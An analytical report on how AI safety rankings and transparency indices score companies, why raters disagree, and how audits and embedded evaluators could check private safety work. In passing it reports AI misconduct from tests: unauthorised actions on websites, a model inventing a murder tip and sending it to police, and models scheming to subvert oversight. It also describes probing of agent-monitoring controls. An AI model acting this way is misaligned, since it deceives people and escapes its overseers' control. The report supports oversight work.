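A rater who simply counted reported incidents would penalise the companies that look for them, because a developer that never searches its records will have none to report. In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unauthorised actions on real websites during its tests, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). In one case, a model made up a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the police, where it went to spam. Anthropic said the cases had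 limited impact.

Published outside reviews are probably biased the other way, making the industry look somewhat better than it is. A company decides whether to let reviewers in, and often what they may look at, so a company with something to hide can refuse.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. A complete log would show raters how often safeguards held and how often they failed, if companies recorded both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to a fair sample. For it, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, without waiting for a scandal. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR documented dozens of incidents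 across the major companies, but its pilot covered only the four developers that FLI ranks highest.

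## Whether more disclosure makes a ranking more credible

Companies would probably score higher if they published more of the safety work that raters now miss. The rankings would become more credible only if raters who read the same new evidence reached similar conclusions, and if those conclusions matched how the companies behave. A project based at Stanford has measured how much AI companies gain by disclosing more. The best evidence on agreement and behaviour comes from research on how raters grade companies in general on things like pollution and labour practices.

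### How much companies gain by disclosing more

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude and Gemini. Its 100 indicators are worth one point each. When the team launched the index with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), it said it wanted to get developers to share more information.

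| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the evidence | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
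| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers searched public documents themselves and let companies rebut the scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same indicators but asked 19 developers to report on each one, and 14 did. The average score rose by 21 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise. Three smaller developers earned about half their points from these new disclosures.

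Fewer companies cooperated the next time. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to write reports. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. Z.ai, which has answered every FLI survey, didn't reply. The researchers compiled reports for six important companies that hadn't written their own, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

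All 13 companies could contest their initial scores. They had a week to respond, and many then exchanged emails and met with the researchers. On average, a company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points. Without this step, the average score would have been about 31.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. The companies that wrote reports may already have been more open. To check, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that writing a report shouldn't affect, because they depend on something already public, such as a model's terms of use. The companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6, and the others scored 3.5. The first group was somewhat more open anyway, but probably not twice as open, so the reports seem to have raised their scores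 considerably.

Disclosure seems to affect Stanford's scores much more than it affected FLI's when companies began answering FLI's survey. That makes sense, because Stanford's team gives a point for the disclosure itself, while FLI's reviewers also judge what the company discloses.

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had added 55 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They had also added companies that scored badly, such as xAI, which scored 14. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only about six points. Some companies did become less open. OpenAI stopped saying whose computers it used to train its model, and Meta released Llama 4 without the kind of technical report it had published for Llama 2.

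The researchers also had an AI agent search for public information on the six companies that hadn't written reports. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, while the researchers found material that the agent had missed on eight. Some of the agent's other finds were irrelevant, so people still had to check them. If careful researchers overlook this much published material, safety raters probably miss some public safety work too, which supports the companies' complaint in a way they haven't mentioned.

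### What Google left out of its own report

Google was one of the seven companies that wrote a report for the 2025 edition, so it could choose what to tell the researchers about Gemini 2.5. It earned one of the five points for disclosing risks and two of the five for disclosing safeguards built into the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned three and four. Unlike them, Google didn't name the outside parties it had contracted to evaluate risks. (Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

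Google acknowledged not disclosing information on 30 of the 100 indicators, and sometimes gave reasons. It said details of its training data could help people poison that data, and figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets. Its other reasons concerned costs, environmental reporting and how it distributes its models. None of the reasons Wan and colleagues list concerns safety testing. This weakens Google DeepMind's complaint, because Google could have described missing tests in its own words and gave no reason for withholding them.

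The same edition also suggests that companies can say more about security than they usually do. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described their measures against theft, partly because the researchers had asked. The researchers believe that this level of detail weakens security little, if at all. But a list of measures doesn't show whether they would stop a capable thief, so it can't replace a grade for security.

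### Why a transparency score isn't a safety score

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It earned the point for evaluating risks by publishing results for its Granite model, including a score of 0.81 out of 1 for avoiding leaks of personal information. It would have earned the same point with a score of 0.2. A company can also earn points for disclosing its water use or the cost of training. On some indicators, it can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

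IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers often want to know what data went into a model and how to guard against attacks, so these companies have a commercial reason, largely unrelated to catastrophic risk, to publish such information.

DeepSeek is a clearer example of how transparency and safety scores can differ. It scored 32 for transparency, only three points behind OpenAI, but that same month FLI gave it 1.02 for safety and OpenAI 2.31. DeepSeek published its model weights and information about its training, which help outside researchers but don't show whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. It earned only two of the ten points for risks and safeguards, while OpenAI earned seven.

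### How far the rankings agree

In July 2025, SaferAI and FLI published ratings on the same day. Five companies appeared in both, so readers can measure how closely the two rankings matched.

| Company | SaferAI's order | FLI's order | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
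| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank and *n* is the number of companies. Here *S* is 6 and *n* is 5, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7.

With only five companies, a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence that the two rankings are related. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would match FLI's at least this well, so two unrelated rankings would agree this closely about 12% of the time.

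The result also depends on small gaps between scores. According to TIME, SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the Future of Life Institute's ranking, xAI scored 1.23 and Meta 1.06, both a D. Swapping either pair would have raised the correlation to 0.9, and swapping both would have raised it to 1.

The two raters weren't fully independent either, because FLI uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its safety frameworks domain. That domain is only a sixth of FLI's overall score, so it can't explain all the agreement, but 0.7 probably overstates how much two independent groups would agree.

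The comparison gave the same result in December 2025 because neither rater had changed its order of the five companies, although the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) full list, reported by Fortune, by then had Z.ai between xAI and Meta. In July 2026, FLI moved Meta ahead of xAI, which raises the correlation with SaferAI's December order to 0.9. SaferAI also updated its ratings that July, but the 0.9 figure doesn't use the update, so it compares rankings from different dates.

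In July 2025, AI Lab Watch placed Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, in that order. The five companies appear in the same order in Stanford's 2025 transparency index, even though AI Lab Watch was meant to grade safety. FLI's December ranking is also similar to the transparency index, with a correlation of 0.71 across the seven companies they share.

This resemblance has two plausible explanations. Companies that do more safety work may also publish more, in which case a ranking based on documents is a reasonable guide. Alternatively, raters who work from documents may partly be measuring how much companies publish, as Google DeepMind's complaint implies. These correlations can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Agreement between rankings is therefore weak evidence that they're accurate, since they could all share the same error.

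### Why raters of ordinary companies disagree

Investors have faced this problem for longer with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged only 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Different agencies' credit ratings, which measure how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

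Berg and colleagues then worked out why the agencies disagreed. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and used regressions to estimate how much each agency's final rating depended on each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%).** Agencies assessed the same thing in different ways. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from workers.
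- **Scope (38%).** Agencies covered different things. One might count lobbying while another ignored it.
- **Weight (6%).** Agencies agreed on what mattered and how to measure it but gave it more or less importance.

Much of the disagreement between SaferAI and FLI over Google DeepMind arises because SaferAI rates only the company's safety framework, while FLI also looks beyond it. Publishing more test results wouldn't change Google DeepMind's SaferAI score unless the company also rewrote its framework.

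But the two raters can judge even the same kind of document differently. In July 2026, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's safety framework a C and Meta's a C-, whereas SaferAI had put Meta one point ahead in December 2025. Both gaps are tiny, and the frameworks may have changed between the two ratings, so this is only weak evidence that the way raters measure affects AI companies' rankings too.

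Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", better known as a halo effect. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they allowed for the company and category being rated. Anthropic got the highest grade outright in four of FLI's six domains in July 2026. It may deserve those grades, but FLI's reviewers know which company they are grading, and several grade more than one domain. FLI could test for a halo effect by having some reviewers grade evidence with the company's name removed, though many would recognise Anthropic anyway.

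SaferAI's and FLI's July 2025 ratings correlate at 0.86 when compared by score instead of rank, the method Berg and colleagues used for ESG ratings. This is higher than the correlation they found between any pair of ESG agencies, but it comes from five companies instead of 924, and both raters scored the same two companies far above the rest. It therefore doesn't show that AI raters have solved the problem of disagreement between raters any better than ESG agencies have.

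### Whether disclosure brings raters together

In *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022), the main study of ESG ratings, Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found that three rating agencies disagreed more, not less, about companies that disclosed more. They found the same pattern when they followed individual companies over time, and after governments made disclosure compulsory. This makes it less likely that the companies that chose to publish were simply harder to rate.

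Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi also found that agencies disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. Two raters can usually agree on whether a company has a written policy. When the company publishes results, they also have to decide what counts as a good result, and often no standard exists for that.

Suppose Google also disclosed that its 350 red-team exercises had found 200 serious flaws. One rater might give it credit for searching so thoroughly, while another might conclude that the models were unsafe. Both would have more information, but they might disagree more than before.

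Scorers for the Stanford index mostly had to decide whether a company had disclosed something. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. If they had given out points at random at the same average rate, they would have agreed on about 52%. They agreed so often largely because they did not have to judge how good a company's work was, which is what safety raters most want to know.

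This isn't a reason for companies to publish less, because disagreement between reviewers who have read detailed results is more useful than consistent grades based on almost no evidence, such as FLI's governance Fs for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. A rater can also make disagreements more useful by explaining them. FLI publishes only average grades, so readers can't tell whether its reviewers agreed more or less after seeing new evidence.

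### Whether ratings match what companies do

American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers can check pollution ratings against actual pollution. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel did this for several hundred large American companies rated by KLD, one of the agencies in Berg and colleagues' study. For each company, KLD listed environmental strengths, such as pollution prevention programmes, and concerns, such as fines and high emissions.

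Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concern" ratings summarized a company's past record fairly well, and that companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more and broke more environmental rules. KLD's "strength" ratings didn't predict pollution or violations. They also found that KLD could have predicted pollution better if it had made fuller use of public data.

This should make AI raters cautious about giving much credit for policies and programmes, which resemble the strengths in KLD's ratings. It also supports FLI's decision to add an indicator for serious incidents, which are closer to the concerns in those ratings. The comparison is loose, though, because factories have to report their emissions, while AI companies can choose not to look for incidents.

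AI raters also have no equivalent of factory emissions records to check their grades against. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that FLI's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. Direct tests of models are the closest substitute. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that safeguards held on the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested, but not on the Google and xAI models.

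That result fits FLI's ranking, which had Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places. It also fits the transparency index, where both companies had disclosed far more about risks and safeguards than Google or xAI. But there were only four companies and two passed, so they would match FLI's top two by chance one time in six.

A different test can also give a different order. In Gray Swan's results, reported by iAfrica, newer Google models resisted prompt injection best. Neither test covers whistleblowing or the security of model weights. Credit agencies can check their ratings against defaults, but as Berg (2025) points out in a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome. AI safety doesn't have one either, and the catastrophes that worry FLI most haven't happened. Researchers can therefore check parts of a ranking, such as resistance to misuse, but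 nobody can yet check the overall grade the way Chatterji and his colleagues checked KLD's.

### Whether companies write documents to fit the indicators

Even if disclosure were a good sign of safe conduct today, it could become a worse one once companies know that raters reward it. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this problem at American law schools by interviewing deans and other staff. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they describe how schools changed their behaviour in response to the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Some admitted students with low test scores to part-time programmes, where their scores didn't count. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates to raise the employment rate. Schools also moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high scores.

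These schools improved their numbers without teaching anyone better, and AI companies could do something similar. SaferAI grades only the text of a company's framework, so a company could reach 51%, the score for matching its peers' best practice, by copying the best passages from its rivals' frameworks and changing nothing else.

No company has been shown to publish safety documents just to raise its score, but xAI's case shows how much a document can help. TIME reported that SaferAI gave xAI 0% in October 2024 and 18% in July 2025. Between those ratings, xAI wrote a draft safety framework, which was a real improvement, and SaferAI changed its method. But xAI still reported only four technical safety staff, and it released Grok 4 without a model card. The rise in its score alone would have given too favourable an impression of the company.

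IBM provides the most direct evidence of an AI company writing to fit a ranking. In 2025, Stanford's team gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues report that almost all of IBM's answers copied the examples' format. Its score rose from 64 to 95. But IBM also gave the public information that few other companies would disclose. It said its model cost about $10 million to build, and it was the only company to name its licensed sources of training data.

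The difference is in what a company has to do to get the point. In earlier editions, a developer could get credit for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". The researchers decided such descriptions weren't useful, and in 2025 they asked for the specific abilities that a company had trained the model to improve. Safety raters could also ask for specifics. A company can easily promise to "test for serious risks", but it can't easily claim that a named outside tester did work it never did, because the tester could deny it.

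Rankings can also improve conduct. KLD, the rater whose strengths ratings failed to predict pollution, greatly expanded the number of companies it covered in the early 2000s. This let Chatterji and Toffel, in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), compare companies' behavior before and after their first rating. Companies that received poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. The effect was stronger where improvements were cheap or the industry was heavily regulated.

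AI companies may respond less strongly to safety rankings than other companies do to ESG ratings. By 2020, investors managing more than $100 trillion had promised to consider ESG information, as Berg and colleagues note, so a poor rating could put off shareholders. No comparable group has promised to use AI safety rankings. Wan and colleagues suggest that large AI companies want to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to earn very high ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in the transparency index, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. If Wan and colleagues are right, companies will mostly respond to rankings by making easy improvements, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, and will be less likely to delay a launch.

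Rankings are harder to manipulate when there are several that use different methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard ESG rating partly because companies could manipulate it and because it would discourage raters from improving their methods. But different methods also give companies mixed signals about what to improve. AI raters' methods already overlap somewhat. FLI borrows SaferAI's criteria, and MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) says that SaferAI scored companies against texts including the EU's code of practice for AI. A company that rewrites its safety framework to satisfy that code could therefore improve its standing with both raters, even if its engineers do nothing differently.

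## Ways to check internal safety work without publishing it

A company could earn credit for private safety work if someone the public trusts examined it and published a conclusion. In a financial audit, for example, auditors examine a company's records in confidence, and investors see the auditors' opinion but not the records.

A rater could examine a company's unpublished safety work itself. For example, Google DeepMind could show two of FLI's panellists its unpublished test results under a confidentiality agreement and let them consider the results when grading. But FLI publishes the evidence behind its grades, and readers would have to take any changes based on confidential results on trust. Companies would probably also hesitate to share confidential material with an organisation that campaigns for tighter regulation. The main proposals therefore call for specialists to examine the work,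 and any rater could use their conclusions.

### Confidential audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside experts to use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. An audit would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how its executives make safety decisions. It would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

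Auditors would interview staff and get access to models' internals, training processes and governance records. A few of the auditors might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a stricter confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for them. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

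The phrase "passed an audit" is vague, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies.

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly speak about one particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
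- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the top level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A rater would need to know an audit's level before giving credit for it, because in a first-level audit a company could withhold a failed test and the auditors might never find out. METR encountered a mild form of this problem with the transcripts OpenAI first selected for it.

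The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that assess AI companies and could gain work if audits became common. They also include two people from SaferAI and Robert Trager of FLI's panel, so some of the people who rate companies from public documents also want better evidence than those documents provide. (Not every author endorses every claim.)

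Parts of the plan already exist, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR announced the results of a test closer to a security audit, in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A rater could use a result like that as evidence that Anthropic let an outsider attack its controls and that the controls had flaws.

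The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already has an indicator for independent review of safety evaluations. In July 2026 it also listed Anthropic's commitment to third-party audits among the company's strengths and advised Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit. FLI credited Anthropic only for the commitment, but in the next edition it can check what the auditors found.

### Evaluators inside the companies

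In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to do the same. Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

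The right to publish soon became a point of dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

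Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over whole reports but does redact confidential information. It said evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and, according to Tom's Guide, already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it will also be able to block what Faculty publishes. A rater should therefore give a favourable report from Faculty less weight than one from METR, at least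 until the terms are public. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will be able to read models' raw reasoning and many records of past training and test runs. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

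OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. A rater could therefore use the public report to give OpenAI credit for its tests of released models, but not to judge how safely OpenAI handles the models it hasn't released.

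Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls during training, in tests and in internal use, and will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. According to terms quoted by the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.

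Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a model had gone into internal use despite failing a safety test. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. This would give a rater a useful but vague warning.

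METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A rater could credit OpenAI for seeking Goodfire's help, but shouldn't count the work as an audit.

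This access falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

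Interviews are less useful if staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but one of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, assessors will hear less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

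### What the law requires

A law can make companies publish information, report it to officials or let an independent auditor examine it. The first two are much more common than the third.

| Rules | What companies must publish | What they must tell the government | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use of models | Not required |
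| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Not required |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI, in force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Serious incidents and, on request, technical documents | No general duty, but the European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed, justify removing it and keep the original for five years. The required justifications help raters a little. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

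Reports to the government are less useful to raters. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents. In Europe, companies that signed the voluntary code of practice, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where these would help to manage the risks. The code also calls for outside evaluators in most cases. European officials may well know more about Google's safety work than FLI does, but FLI can't base a higher grade on documents it hasn't seen.

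Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Their usefulness to raters will depend on how much of each audit becomes public. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither version would have required frontier developers to commission an audit, but a register would help raters tell a qualified auditor from a consultant who favors the developer.

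Lawsuits can also make internal records public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But court cases tend to reveal failures and come too late for a rater to learn much about everyday work from them.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026 and agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't say how those reviews should work. A company could honour it with either a thorough audit or a short test of one model, and it couldn't be fined for choosing the short test.

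OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Google, which made the same commitments, could address its complaint that raters miss some of its safety work by commissioning a review of that work and publishing the conclusion.

### How a rater could grade the protection of model weights

If a company says it protects its model weights well but, for good reasons, publishes no details, a rater might have any of four kinds of evidence about that claim.

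The first is a statement to the press that the company has "industry-leading security". A rater shouldn't give credit for this, because a company with poor security could say the same and the phrase is too vague to prove false.

A company can give more specific survey answers about its security without helping anyone steal its model weights. It could say, for example, that every employee uses multifactor authentication, that fewer than 50 people can copy the weights, and that a named firm tested its defences last year by trying to break in. Naming outside testers also helps. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). A rater could give partial credit for such answers, though the answers wouldn't show whether the defences work.

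The third kind is a filing with a regulator. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it secures the weights of unreleased models, though it can redact sensitive details. EU law requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. If a regulator has the full account, a rater knows that officials could ask questions, but not whether they have asked any or found the answers satisfactory. The filing therefore earns credit for compliance but very little for security, unless the regulator publishes a finding.

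A rater could learn much more from an auditor's conclusion. It might read: "We tested the controls on the company's two most capable models in May. They would probably stop a criminal group but not a determined state. We did not examine data centres run by suppliers." This would help a thief very little. The rater could give the company credit for resisting criminals but not states, and leave the suppliers' data centres ungraded.

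The credit should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when any of them no longer holds. If the company moved its weights to a new data centre in June, a rater shouldn't still rely on the May result in December.

To illustrate with invented numbers how useful each kind of evidence is, suppose that half of companies protect their model weights well and half don't.

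| Evidence | Strong companies that could produce it | Weak companies that could produce it | Chance that a company with this evidence is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague press statement | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Specific survey answers | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Compulsory filing that nobody has assessed | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Pass from a strict auditor | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| Pass from a lenient auditor | 95% | 70% | 58% |

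On these numbers, a lenient auditor's approval is weaker evidence than a good survey answer. Passing an audit helps a deserving company only if the auditor would have failed an undeserving one.

FLI would have to add an indicator for weight security before it could use any of this. A few credible audits would remove its main reason for not having one.

### Whether auditors can be independent

An auditor who depends on a company for money or access has a reason to be lenient. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Refusing payment doesn't fully solve this, as METR's worry about scaring off other companies showed.

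Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

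AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't choose a lenient one, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors other than fees from the company under audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this work deserves priority, though someone would need to pay into a central fund, and AI auditors have nothing to measure that is as simple as factory smoke.

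In the meantime, raters can ask companies about their evaluators' financial and governance ties, as FLI did in its 2026 survey. A rater who knows about those ties can discount a report accordingly, although disclosure doesn't make the evaluator any stricter.

### Scope, leaks and cost

A company can also get a good report by letting auditors look only where it is strong. If METR finds nothing alarming in OpenAI's largest training run, that will be little evidence about the company's other models and no evidence about its defences against theft. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company over time. More simply, a rater can give credit only for what the auditor examined. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI refused, which will make that easier.

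An audit with a well-chosen scope can still give an unreliable answer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative about a model's behavior outside the settings in which researchers tested it. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to predict whether a model will behave well next year. It matters less for much of the internal work that companies want credit for. For example, an auditor can read a launch forum's records to find out whether it has ever blocked a release.

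Reuters reports that companies also fear evaluators will take secrets to rivals. It says the measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban seems reasonable, though it would further limit how many companies the few available experts could evaluate at once. Having employees watch could do real harm, because engineers are unlikely to admit a problem while a colleague is listening. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems, so the risk of leaks justifies strict rules but not refusing audits altogether.

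A company may also want time to fix a security flaw before an evaluator describes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this request in the principles it published for outside assessors in September. The request is fair if the delay has a fixed limit. Without one, a company could hold back bad news until a rater has stopped collecting evidence.

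Thorough audits take a lot of skilled labour. Apollo's six people will spend a combined total of about 500 working days at OpenAI over four months. The three investigators who went there after the Hugging Face attack spent six days each, or 18 in total. Most of the groups that do this work are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still lacks a viable business model. OpenAI and Google can afford an audit of Apollo's size, but a small developer might not be able to. Brundage and colleagues would ask less of most developers and reserve the second level for those closest to the state of the art. Raters could follow the same rule, so that a small company doesn't lose marks for lacking an audit it can't afford.
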